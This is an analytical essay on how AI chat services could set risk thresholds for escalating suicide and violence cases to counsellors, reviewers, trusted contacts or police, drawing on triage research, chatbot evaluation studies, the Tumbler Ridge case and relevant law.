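*p* > (Δ*C* + Δ*P*) / (Δ*B* + Δ*C*).

In the invented service, a call the next day prevents 25 units of harm in an emergency and a live transfer prevents 50, while a false alarm does 1 unit of harm either way. If other staff have plenty of time for the calls, a call is worth making above a score of 1/26, or 3.8%. Moving someone from a call to a live transfer prevents another 25 units in an emergency and does no extra harm in a false alarm, so the only thing to weigh against it is the counsellors' time. The last live place goes to someone in band B, whose score is 15%, so the move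 prevents an expected 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 units of harm. This is the shadow price of a live place, and dividing it by 25 gives a live transfer threshold of 15%.

| Risk score | Response |
|---|---|
| 15% or more | Live transfer while places last, then a call the next day |
| 3.8% to 15% | A call the next day |
| Below 3.8% | A helpline number, and the software continues |

The threshold for a live transfer is the same as before, but the shadow price has fallen from 6.65 units to 3.75, because a person who misses out on a counsellor now gets a call instead of nothing. A manager deciding whether to hire more counsellors should use the lower figure.

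A risk score does not measure how soon the danger will come. Someone who will almost certainly need help this month may lose nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but tomorrow is too late for someone in danger tonight. The service should give its live places to the people who would lose most by waiting, so it needs to estimate when the danger will come as well as how likely it is.

### Triage in hospitals and ambulances

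More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). A nurse first decides whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment, which means level 1. If not, the nurse looks for a high-risk condition, new confusion, or severe pain or distress, any of which means level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a level 3 patient up to level 2.

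Only the top two levels are mainly about danger. The lower three sort patients by how much work their care will take, which lets a hospital treat quick cases in a separate area so they don't wait behind slow ones. A chat service could likewise separate a person who needs the number of a local clinic from one who needs an hour of conversation, even if neither is at much risk.

The scale is weakest in the middle. In the hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, nurses put 61% of visits in level 3, which does little to show which of those patients should go first. Nurses also disagree about which level to assign, and *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* cites agreement scores from 0.46 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

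Ambulance crews use triage to choose a hospital. Under the American guidelines, injured patients with the most serious signs, such as a stab wound to the chest or an inability to follow simple commands, should go to the highest-level trauma centre within reach. Patients with signs of moderate risk, such as a long fall or the use of blood thinners, should go to a trauma centre if possible, but it need not be the highest level. Everyone else can go to an ordinary hospital.

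### The trauma norm

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. The Committee on Trauma of the American College of Surgeons aims for under-triage of at most about 5% and accepts over-triage of 25% to 35% to achieve this. These figures reflect surgeons' judgement of what a trauma system can manage, rather than a calculation from measured harms. Earlier guidance treated under-triage of 5% to 10% as unavoidable and accepted over-triage of 30% to 50%.

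Under-triage and over-triage percentages can mean different things because people divide by different totals. Researchers who study ambulances usually define under-triage as the share of seriously injured patients whom crews don't take to a major trauma centre, and over-triage as the share of less seriously injured patients whom they do. Hospitals reviewing when to call out the full trauma team often define under-triage as the share of patients without a full team who turn out to be seriously injured, and over-triage as the share of full call-outs for patients who turn out not to be seriously injured.

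Neither version suits the invented service. With the ambulance definition, over-triage of 25% to 35% would allow 25,000 to 35,000 false alarms a day, but the counsellors can take only 200 transfers. Even that many false alarms would not bring under-triage down to 5%, because the service would have to find half of the ten emergencies in band D, which means transferring about 50,000 people. With the hospital definition, a service that never escalated anyone would miss every emergency and still have under-triage of only 0.1%, well within the norm.

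The ambulance version makes sense for trauma because serious injury is fairly common among injured patients. If 50 of every 1,000 are seriously hurt, under-triage of 5% and over-triage of 35% mean about 48 correct trips to a trauma centre and 333 unnecessary ones, or about seven unnecessary trips for each correct one. The same percentages at the invented service's base rate would mean about 370 false alarms for each emergency caught. An unnecessary trip to a trauma centre also differs from an unwanted intervention in a conversation about suicide, so a service should set its own balance using its cost ratio and capacity instead of the surgeons' figures.

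### Errors in 5.3 million visits

The largest test of the ESI shows that many emergencies can be missed even when the rate of under-triage is low. Sax and colleagues examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five doctors and three nurses agreed on how to identify triage errors from what happened to patients afterwards. For example, level 3 was not urgent enough for a patient who then needed a treatment on a list of critical treatments, and too urgent for a patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource.

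By these definitions, nurses rated 3.3% of visits too low and 28.9% too high, and both figures look acceptable by the trauma norm. The 3.3% is small because it is a share of all visits, most of which were by patients who were not critically ill. Among patients who went on to need a critical treatment, nurses had put only 65.9% in the top two levels.

The researchers considered about a third of the under-triage clinically meaningful. They also judged the nurses with hindsight, and some patients may have got worse after a reasonable first assessment. Many of the under-triaged level 3 patients needed concentrated sugar for low blood glucose, and more than half of that group took insulin or a similar medicine. Flagging these medicines on the patient's record would be a fairly easy way to warn the nurse. A chat service might similarly flag a past suicide attempt if the user had agreed to share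 it.

Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage, after adjustment for other differences. Raising or lowering the threshold for everyone would not solve this, because both errors were more likely for Black patients.

A different definition of over-triage and under-triage can produce very different rates. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, compared ESI levels with where patients went after the emergency department and reported over-triage of 65.5% and under-triage of 1.3%. The patients were different too, but anyone comparing two services should check the definitions before the percentages.

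### How chatbots sort psychiatric cases

Chatbots now make similar judgements whenever someone asks whether a problem can wait. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested these judgements with 112 invented psychiatric cases. For each case, the chatbot read one message containing all the relevant facts and chose between routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment.

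The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, and in all 23 they recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. When a panel of clinicians judged which cases were emergencies, the under-triage rate was 8.1%. In most of the misses, the chatbot described a person who could no longer look after themselves or stay safe, but chose the lower urgency level because the person was not suicidal or violent.

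The chatbots overestimated urgency far more often than they underestimated it. They rated 80.4% of the cases that needed assessment within a week as more urgent than that, and 47.6% of the cases that needed it within 24 to 48 hours as emergencies. This would matter a great deal to a service with few counsellors. If 10 of 100 people needed help immediately and the other 90 needed it within 24 to 48 hours, the chatbots would rate about 9 of the 10 and 43 of the 90 as emergencies. Fewer than one in five of the people rated as emergencies would need immediate help.

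The researchers attributed much of the problem to where the chatbots drew the lines between levels. Most chatbots ranked the cases in roughly the right order, but one might call a case an emergency when another called it urgent. Converting each chatbot's levels to corrected ones raised average accuracy from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none of the 13 chatbots in that test caught fewer emergencies. The new messages described the same patients in different words, so the correction still needs to be tested on new patients.

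A service cannot use a chatbot's stated confidence as a risk score. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 that missed an emergency.

### Why tests of health chatbots disagree

A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer health questions and help people judge how soon to see a clinician, gave a much more alarming result. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 medical cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 responses. ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It also overstated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that people could safely monitor at home, though it sent none of those to an emergency department.

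The 51.6% is 33 errors in 64 responses, which came from only four case descriptions. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. The test therefore shows a serious weakness with emergencies that develop gradually, but it cannot establish a failure rate for emergencies in general.

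The form of the answer also matters. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four cases to six other models. With the original instructions, which required a letter from A to D and forbade questions, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and allowed ordinary prose, the figure rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but required a single letter, it fell to 21%.

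Many of the prose answers recommended same-day care, and a trip to the emergency department if a home test result was bad or symptoms returned. The scale had no level for such conditional advice, so the judges usually scored it as care within 24 to 48 hours. But in a separate test by the same team, with a different description of asthma, the models did better in prose. Three of the five models chose the letter for emergency care in at most 24% of runs, but recommended emergency care in every run when they could answer freely. A test with only one format may therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

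Patients may also reveal the facts gradually. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models medical cases in stages and recorded what each model advised at every stage. The table shows the results for models given a short instruction to be brief, safe and practical.

| Test | Systems | Emergencies or urgent cases rated too low | Less urgent cases rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | 5.5% | 80.4% of cases needing assessment within a week |
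| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, medical cases | 51.6% | 64.8% of cases suitable for home care |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models, four of the same medical cases | 17% to 50%, depending on format | Not applicable to these four cases |
| Hua and colleagues | 11 models, facts given in stages | 9.8% to 56.9%, depending on model | 0.5% to 16.5% wrongly sent for urgent care |

The psychiatric result seems less sensitive to format. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots still recognised 96.2% of emergencies. But the messages in that test were complete and had a median length of 564 words, while someone in distress may write only a few words.

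Other recent tests fall between these results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, with 50 responses from each. *Large language models for late-life depression* found under-triage of 10% to 22%, and the best of its three chatbots gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 cases. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed primary care tools and found rates from 2% to 17.2%. The range is wide partly because one study counted an error only if it could cause harm.

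The mix of cases can also inflate reported accuracy. Six models averaged 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50%. In a chat service, where perhaps one conversation in 1,000 is an emergency, the same program would almost always be wrong. A service should therefore test its system on its own mix of conversations, using the same form of answer that triggers a response in real use.

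Even the response that uses the fewest resources needs testing. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of the 988 Lifeline, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared unpredictably. For one patient who had thought about a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results. The written advice was to seek prompt care in both cases. In a sound set of thresholds, anyone who qualifies for a stronger response also qualifies for every response that uses fewer resources and could help.

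### Asking another question

Often the best next step is to ask another question, which takes none of the counsellors' time and can separate people who have the same score. Suppose the invented service asks the 200 people in band B whether they can stay safe tonight. If 21 of the 30 people in an emergency say no, along with 34 of the other 170, then the 55 who said no have a 38% risk and the remaining 145 have a 6% risk. The counsellors can then take all of band A, the group of 55, and 65 of the remaining 145, and reach about 65 emergencies a day instead of 58.

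The gain depends on honest answers, and some people will hide their thoughts or leave. The gain would disappear if the question made more than about a quarter of the people in danger stop writing. Ajmani and colleagues argue that a good chatbot response should make a person more ready to take a positive step and less likely to take a harmful one. By that standard, a question that sounds like a form could do harm even if it improved the score.

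Current models often fail to ask for missing information. In the test by Hua and colleagues, when a case lacked enough information to choose a level of care, the models asked for more only 19.0% of the time without special instructions and 33.5% with the short instruction. They usually recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. Someone who accepts that advice may never mention the symptom that would have made the case urgent.

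The service could also have another model check the 780 conversations in bands A to C. If it removed half of the false alarms and 5% of the emergencies, 345 false alarms and about 85 emergencies would remain. People would have far fewer conversations to read, but still more than twice as many as the counsellors can take.

A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the psychiatric test, all 23 missed emergencies came from nine of the 28 emergency cases. Chatbots from five companies under-triaged the same patient, who had delirium and was refusing food, fluids and essential medication. In cases like this, a second check could remove patients whom the first model had placed just above the threshold. The service should measure how often both models fail on the same emergency instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

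### Paying people to read first

Human reviewers can read a conversation much faster than a counsellor can hold one. Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses review hospital alerts in this way. In the invented service, reviewers would need 39 hours a day to spend three minutes on each of the 780 conversations in bands A to C. Suppose they pass on 90% of the emergencies and 15% of the false alarms. The counsellors then receive 81 emergencies and about 104 false alarms. The total of about 185 cases fits within their 200 places.

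The service could instead spend those 39 hours on more counselling. That is enough time for 78 extra transfers, making 278 in all, and the counsellors would reach about 70 emergencies.

| Arrangement | Hours of review a day | Transfers a day | Emergencies reached | False alarms transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first, no review | 0 | 200 | 58 | 142 |
| 39 more hours of counselling | 0 | 278 | 70 | 208 |
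| Review bands A to C | 39 | 185 | 81 | 104 |
| Transfer band A at once, review B and C | 35 | 200 | 80 | 120 |

Review works better because it replaces many half-hour conversations with three-minute readings. Counsellors also receive half as many false alarms as they would with extra counselling, which should help with alarm fatigue, although the reviewers face 690 false alarms themselves.

Three minutes is a reasonable guess for the time needed to review a short conversation. In the study of patients with chest pain or breathlessness, triage took 2.38 minutes on average. A 564-word message takes about as long to read at 238 words a minute, the speed that Hua and colleagues cite. Longer conversations would take more time, but review would still reach more emergencies than the same hours of counselling as long as each reading took less than about 14 minutes. This is because, after bands A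 and B, the extra counsellors would be taking people from band C, where only 4% are in an emergency.

### When review makes things worse

Reviewer error is a bigger threat. The advantage over extra counselling disappears if reviewers pass on fewer than 77% of the emergencies. If they did only as well as the Kaiser nurses, who gave a high urgency level to 65.9% of critically ill patients and 16.6% of other patients, 59 emergencies would reach a counsellor, only one more than with no reviewers. The reviewers would be reading about a psychiatric crisis rather than examining a patient, but that is not obviously easier. In the clinicians' panel used by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two clinicians who read the same case summary chose the same level only 63% of the time.

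If reviewers pass on more than about 17% of the false alarms, the counsellors no longer have room for every case. At 30%, the counsellors would receive 288 cases and reach about 56 emergencies if they took cases in order of arrival. Taking the cases with the highest original risk scores first would raise this to about 71, so the service should keep using the score after a human has read the case.

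Delay is the other danger, because people may stop writing while they wait. Review reaches 81 emergencies and extra counselling reaches 70, so review loses its advantage if about 14% of the people it passes on leave while waiting. That would take about seven minutes if 2% of people in an emergency leave each minute, or about 15 minutes if 1% do.

The reviewers need idle time to keep within those limits. With two reviewers on duty at all hours and conversations arriving evenly, the Erlang C formula gives an average wait of nearly six minutes before a three-minute reading. With that delay and a loss of 2% a minute, the service would have done better to hire counsellors. With three reviewers, the average wait falls to 37 seconds. Three reviewers need 72 available hours a day. The counsellors would need about the same number to do 39 hours of extra work with their usual idle time, so the comparison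 remains fair.

I would not review band A. Half of the people in it are in an emergency, and a reviewer would delay all of them and wrongly stop four. If the service transfers them immediately and reviews only bands B and C, the counsellors reach about 80 emergencies, almost as many as with a full review. Reviewer errors also matter much less under this arrangement. If the reviewers were no more accurate than the Kaiser nurses, the counsellors would still reach about 70.

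### Crisis Text Line's queue

At Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose trained volunteers answer people by text message, an algorithm estimates the risk of suicide from each person's opening messages. It moves those at the highest risk to the front of the queue, even if others wrote first. The charity used its past conversations to learn which words signal danger, and some of those words predicted a need for emergency services better than "suicide" did.

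A volunteer then makes a second assessment by asking about suicidal thoughts, any plan, access to means, and timing. Paid supervisors follow the conversations and decide whether to contact emergency services. The software affects how long someone waits for a volunteer, while people make the more serious decisions.

An error by the algorithm does less damage here than in the invented service. A texter whose score is too low waits longer but still reaches a volunteer, unless they give up first. This works because everyone in the queue has asked to talk to someone. A general chatbot with 100,000 conversations a day cannot queue them all, so it still needs a threshold for joining the queue.

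On a busy night, strict ordering by risk could leave people with low scores waiting for hours while higher-risk arrivals overtake them. The invented service could prevent this by adding one percentage point to a person's score for each minute of waiting. Someone in band B would then overtake a new arrival from band A after waiting 35 minutes. To judge whether that is too soon, the service would have to measure how quickly waiting harms each group.

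### Trusted Contact

A friend or relative can respond when no counsellor is free, and may know the person better than a counsellor would. OpenAI's opt-in Trusted Contact scheme, launched in May 2026, uses this kind of help as one step in a series. When automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their contact. OpenAI says ChatGPT also encourages the user to reach out to the contact before it does, and suggests ways to start the conversation.

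A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation only after that, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the message says that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in, but includes none of the conversation. OpenAI advises contacts to find a private moment, listen and help the person get more support.

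Telling the user first gives them a chance to act for themselves and avoids a secret report to a relative. But it also prevents reviewers from undoing every effect of a false alarm. A novelist whose story triggers the monitoring will learn that someone may read it, even if the reviewer dismisses the case minutes later. The automated threshold should therefore be stricter than it would be if users couldn't see the first stage.

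An hour's wait is reasonable for someone who will be in danger all evening, but far too long for someone who may act within minutes. Each account can have only one contact, who may be asleep or at work. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service, and ChatGPT still suggests crisis lines. Those lines can also be busy, and OpenAI advises people who can't get through to keep trying or use another method, such as text or chat.

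Few people may know that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer who had never used ChatGPT created an account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

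The experts NPR interviewed saw some value in it. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple, and people in her focus groups had wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said OpenAI should ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which may stop them from naming a contact.

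Low enrolment would limit the feature more than any threshold could. Suppose that 5% of people in danger have a contact, the software detects 90% of their emergencies, reviewers approve 90% of those, and half of the contacts respond in time. Only 2% of the people in danger would get help this way. Perfect detection and review would raise this to 2.5%, while increasing enrolment to 50% instead would raise it to 20%. Higher enrolment would send more cases to the reviewers, so OpenAI would need a larger team to meet its one-hour target.

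The contact has to decide what to do based on very little information. OpenAI's sample message says that contacts are not responsible for keeping the person safe, and tells them to call local emergency services if they are worried about immediate safety. So some of these cases will end with a police visit, even though no one at OpenAI called the police.

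## Sending cases to police, schools and other outside responders

The invented service pays its own counsellors, so if it sets the threshold too low, its queue grows and its managers notice. A company that sends cases to the police, a school or a crisis line also chooses its threshold, but it gets no such warning because another organisation supplies the responders and bears most of the burden of false alarms.

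### Who pays for each error

Suppose the invented service asks the police to visit people instead of transferring them to counsellors. A visit averts 200 units of harm in an emergency and does 10 units of harm to the person otherwise. Either way, it takes officers' time worth 10 units to other people. By the shadow-price formula, a visit does more good than harm at scores above (10 + 10) / (200 + 10), or 9.5%.

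The company may weigh these outcomes differently. If it expects blame for every missed emergency, it will count all 200 units for each one. It may count only 2 of the 10 units of harm to a person visited by mistake, because few of these people complain, and ignore the officers' time. Its threshold is then 2/202, or about 1%. Another company might worry more about privacy and losing users. If it counts 40 units for each mistaken referral, because frightened customers leave, and only 60 for each missed emergency, because most never become public, its threshold is 40/100, or 40%.

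| Costs that the threshold reflects | Threshold | Police visits a day | Emergencies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 9.5% | 280 | 70 |
| Those of a company that fears blame | 1% | 780 | 90 |
| Those of a company that fears losing users | 40% | 80 | 40 |

The company that fears blame sends the police on 500 extra visits to people in band C, and these visits do an average of 11.6 units more harm than good. The company that fears losing users doesn't send the police to 200 people in band B, for whom a visit would have done 11.5 units more good than harm.

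Lawsuits currently push companies towards reporting cases unnecessarily. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reported 30 new suits over a single school shooting. People can also sue over a mistaken police visit, but they may never learn that a chatbot company caused it.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June.

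According to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her conversations several times that month. Around a dozen employees read these chats, in which she had described scenes of gun violence, and some wanted to tell the police in Canada. Those employees saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm to others, according to The Next Web (2026), which credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet the standard for a referral.

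OpenAI described that standard in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police.

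The letter says only that this work began "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about exactly when the changes took effect. If the changes came before the shooting, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned.

OpenAI also missed a second chance because its system for catching banned users did not detect another account Van Rootselaar had opened. The company found the account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised Canada better detection of repeat offenders, periodic reviews of the automated thresholds and a direct point of contact for Canadian police.

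British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that company leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It claims in its filing that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy" and accuses OpenAI of advertising inadequate and unenforced protections. No court has tested these allegations.

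In response to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI argued in September that courts in British Columbia should hear the victims' claims because the shooting involved local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. In a motion that became public in December, it argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises the motion, in which OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. The company says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier written in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

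### What OpenAI could have known in June 2025

The deaths show that OpenAI missed an emergency, but they do not show that its threshold was wrong, because any threshold that excludes some cases will sometimes miss an emergency. A fair judgement has to use what reviewers could see at the time, which was the violent scenarios and the repeated flags, without the second account's later conversations or the knowledge that an attack would follow.

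The recommendation to call the police is important evidence because some of the reviewers made it before anyone was hurt. How important depends on how often reviewers recommended calling the police. If they did so five times a year, the company's leaders overruled a rare and serious warning, but if they did so five times a day, this one may have looked like hundreds of others that turned out to be false alarms.

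The number of banned accounts that resembled this one also matters, and O'Leary's letter does not give it. Suppose there were 1,000, that one of the users went on to kill eight people, and that police contact had a one-in-five chance of stopping her. Referring all 1,000 would save 1.6 lives on average, or one for every 625 referrals. Many people would accept that rate if a referral led to a check of police records, but fewer would if it led to armed officers at the door. If there were 100,000 similar accounts and still only one killer, it would take 62,500 referrals to save one life.

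Even without hindsight, requiring harm to be imminent was a weakness in the standard, because someone planning violence may prepare for months and the best time to intervene may be early. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew the date would have struggled to call it imminent in June. In its April 2026 description of its policy, OpenAI still says it notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", though it adds that a user need not mention a target, means and timing. The wording is close to the old standard, yet the company says it would now make the opposite decision about the same account, so outsiders can't tell from the wording where the threshold lies.

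OpenAI's count of 1,800 refusals to one person supports the claim that ChatGPT often declined to help, but so many refusals are also a warning sign. If many of them came before the ban, a threshold based on each user's whole history might have ranked her far above people who asked one disturbing question.

### More than 200 police referrals in three months

OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little more than two a day worldwide. The company says they are helping to disrupt violent plots, but confirming this would take three other figures as well as the number of referrals.

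One relevant figure is the number of cases the software flagged. If reviewers read 400 flagged cases and referred 200, the automated threshold was already strict and people removed only half of what it let through. If they read 40,000 and referred 200, they did nearly all the sorting, and their mistakes would matter more than the software's.

Another unknown is how many referrals proved to be real. If 20 did, the predictive value was about 10%, and if 150 did, it was about 75%. Knowing this still wouldn't show how many dangerous people were never referred. With 150 real cases referred, sensitivity (the share of dangerous people referred) would be 75% if 200 dangerous people had used ChatGPT that quarter, and 7.5% if 2,000 had.

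The third is the number of referrals in earlier quarters. OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible, so a rise would be unsurprising, but more users, better detection or more violent plans could also cause one. To tell these causes apart, OpenAI could apply its old and new criteria to the same sample of past cases. It may already be doing something similar. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Solomon asked the company to recheck a year of flagged messages and that, according to him, Altman said reassessments had begun.

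OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases instead of giving totals. In one, as Rijo describes it, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the child's life or led to a man being jailed over words he never meant to act on. A service that wants to count "real" emergencies has to decide how to count a case like this before a court has ruled on it.

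The first Community Safety Report could supply these numbers. It is due in early 2027, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing referral outcomes.

Two referrals a day from OpenAI, spread over many countries, cannot be overloading police. Limited police time is therefore a poor reason for the company to keep its current threshold, but it would become a good one if new laws or lawsuits increased referrals a hundredfold.

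### Alerts from school software

Schools have more experience receiving alerts from outside companies. Gaggle sells software that scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems, and its staff review flagged material before alerting the school. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported that Gaggle had alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms triggered by homework.

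The remaining third, about 400 incidents, deserved attention, so staff looked at roughly three alerts for each one that did. That predictive value is higher than the invented service's 25% for bands A and B together. But an incident that deserves attention may be much less serious than an emergency, and the figures do not show how many pupils in trouble the software missed.

The AP reported that a school called in photography students because Gaggle's software had wrongly detected nudity in their work. District officials said they had since changed the settings to reduce false alarms. The district could do this because it is Gaggle's customer, and it can also complain or cancel its contract. A police force that receives referrals from OpenAI doesn't have a contract or settings it can change.

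Alerts do more harm when they go beyond the school. In Polk County, Florida, the AP found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Police there arrested a 13-year-old girl over a joke in an online chat, and her mother said she spent the night in a cell. Teachers who knew the girl might have recognised the joke, but the law left them little discretion. Gaggle's chief executive told the AP that he wished the school had treated the incident as a teachable moment.

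Police contact prompted by school monitoring software may be common. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, 44% of teachers at schools with the software said police had contacted at least one student because of it. In interviews for a 2023 RAND report, school staff described using the software to find suicidal students they would otherwise have missed. But RAND also found little research on how accurate the software is or whether it prevents harm.

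The Washington Post found 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which American police officers shot and killed a person they had been called to help. Nobody knows the total number of such calls, so this figure does not give the risk per visit. A company choosing a threshold should still count the chance of a death, and the lasting distrust that an unwanted visit can leave, as part of the harm of a false alarm.

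### Suicidal users and the police

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer threats against other people to the police but was "currently not referring self-harm cases", out of respect for users' privacy. It has not publicly reversed this position for adults, though its April 2026 policy does not repeat it. That policy mentions police referrals only for harm to others. For people at risk of suicide, it describes crisis resources, encouragement to seek help and alerts to parents. The Trusted Contact scheme later added alerts to a chosen adult.

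OpenAI changed its position for teenagers within weeks. In September 2025, Altman wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. OpenAI has not said how often it has done this. The policy depends on alerts that may not work well. The Youth AI Safety Institute received none when its testers discussed suicide on accounts linked to a parent.

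It makes sense to treat threats to others differently from suicide risk. Someone planning to attack a school will not agree to a safety plan, and the potential victims cannot protect themselves unless somebody warns them. A suicidal person can often accept help voluntarily, and fear of the police may stop them from mentioning the danger. But a blanket rule against calling the police in suicide cases would leave no way to help an adult who has already taken an overdose and will not call an ambulance. An ambulance would be better than a police car, though in many places the same emergency number sends both.

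### What the law requires

American law has long imposed a duty to protect on some professionals. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case, a student had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and then killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an intended victim. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty because it is not a psychotherapist whose patient has seriously threatened an identifiable person. It made a similar argument over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and also said that it could not have known the attacker's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

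A therapist has clinical training, knows the patient and has perhaps a few dozen patients to think about. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only from what they type, but it also runs software that looks for dangerous users and employs people to judge them. Once a dozen employees are discussing whether to call the police about one person, the company seems more like a therapist than a telephone network. As of early December 2026, the courts had not settled which comparison applies.

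The newer laws in New York and California on companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social or emotional needs, require referrals to crisis services but not live transfers or calls to the police. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish a protocol that includes such referrals. It also lets people harmed by violations sue. How far either law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT depends on how courts read its definition of a companion.

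These laws penalise operators for showing too few helpline numbers, but not for showing too many. An unnecessary helpline number does little harm to the user, but the crisis line has to find counsellors for everyone who calls. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made, but need not report how many users called or whether anyone answered.

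Other laws permit a referral without requiring one. American law lets communications companies disclose messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and Canadian privacy law has a similar exception. It is unclear whether the American statute covers chatbots. In a December ruling on whether to seal Van Rootselaar's chats, a federal judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the statute applied to ChatGPT. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, but it is not settled whether a private chat with a chatbot counts as hosting.

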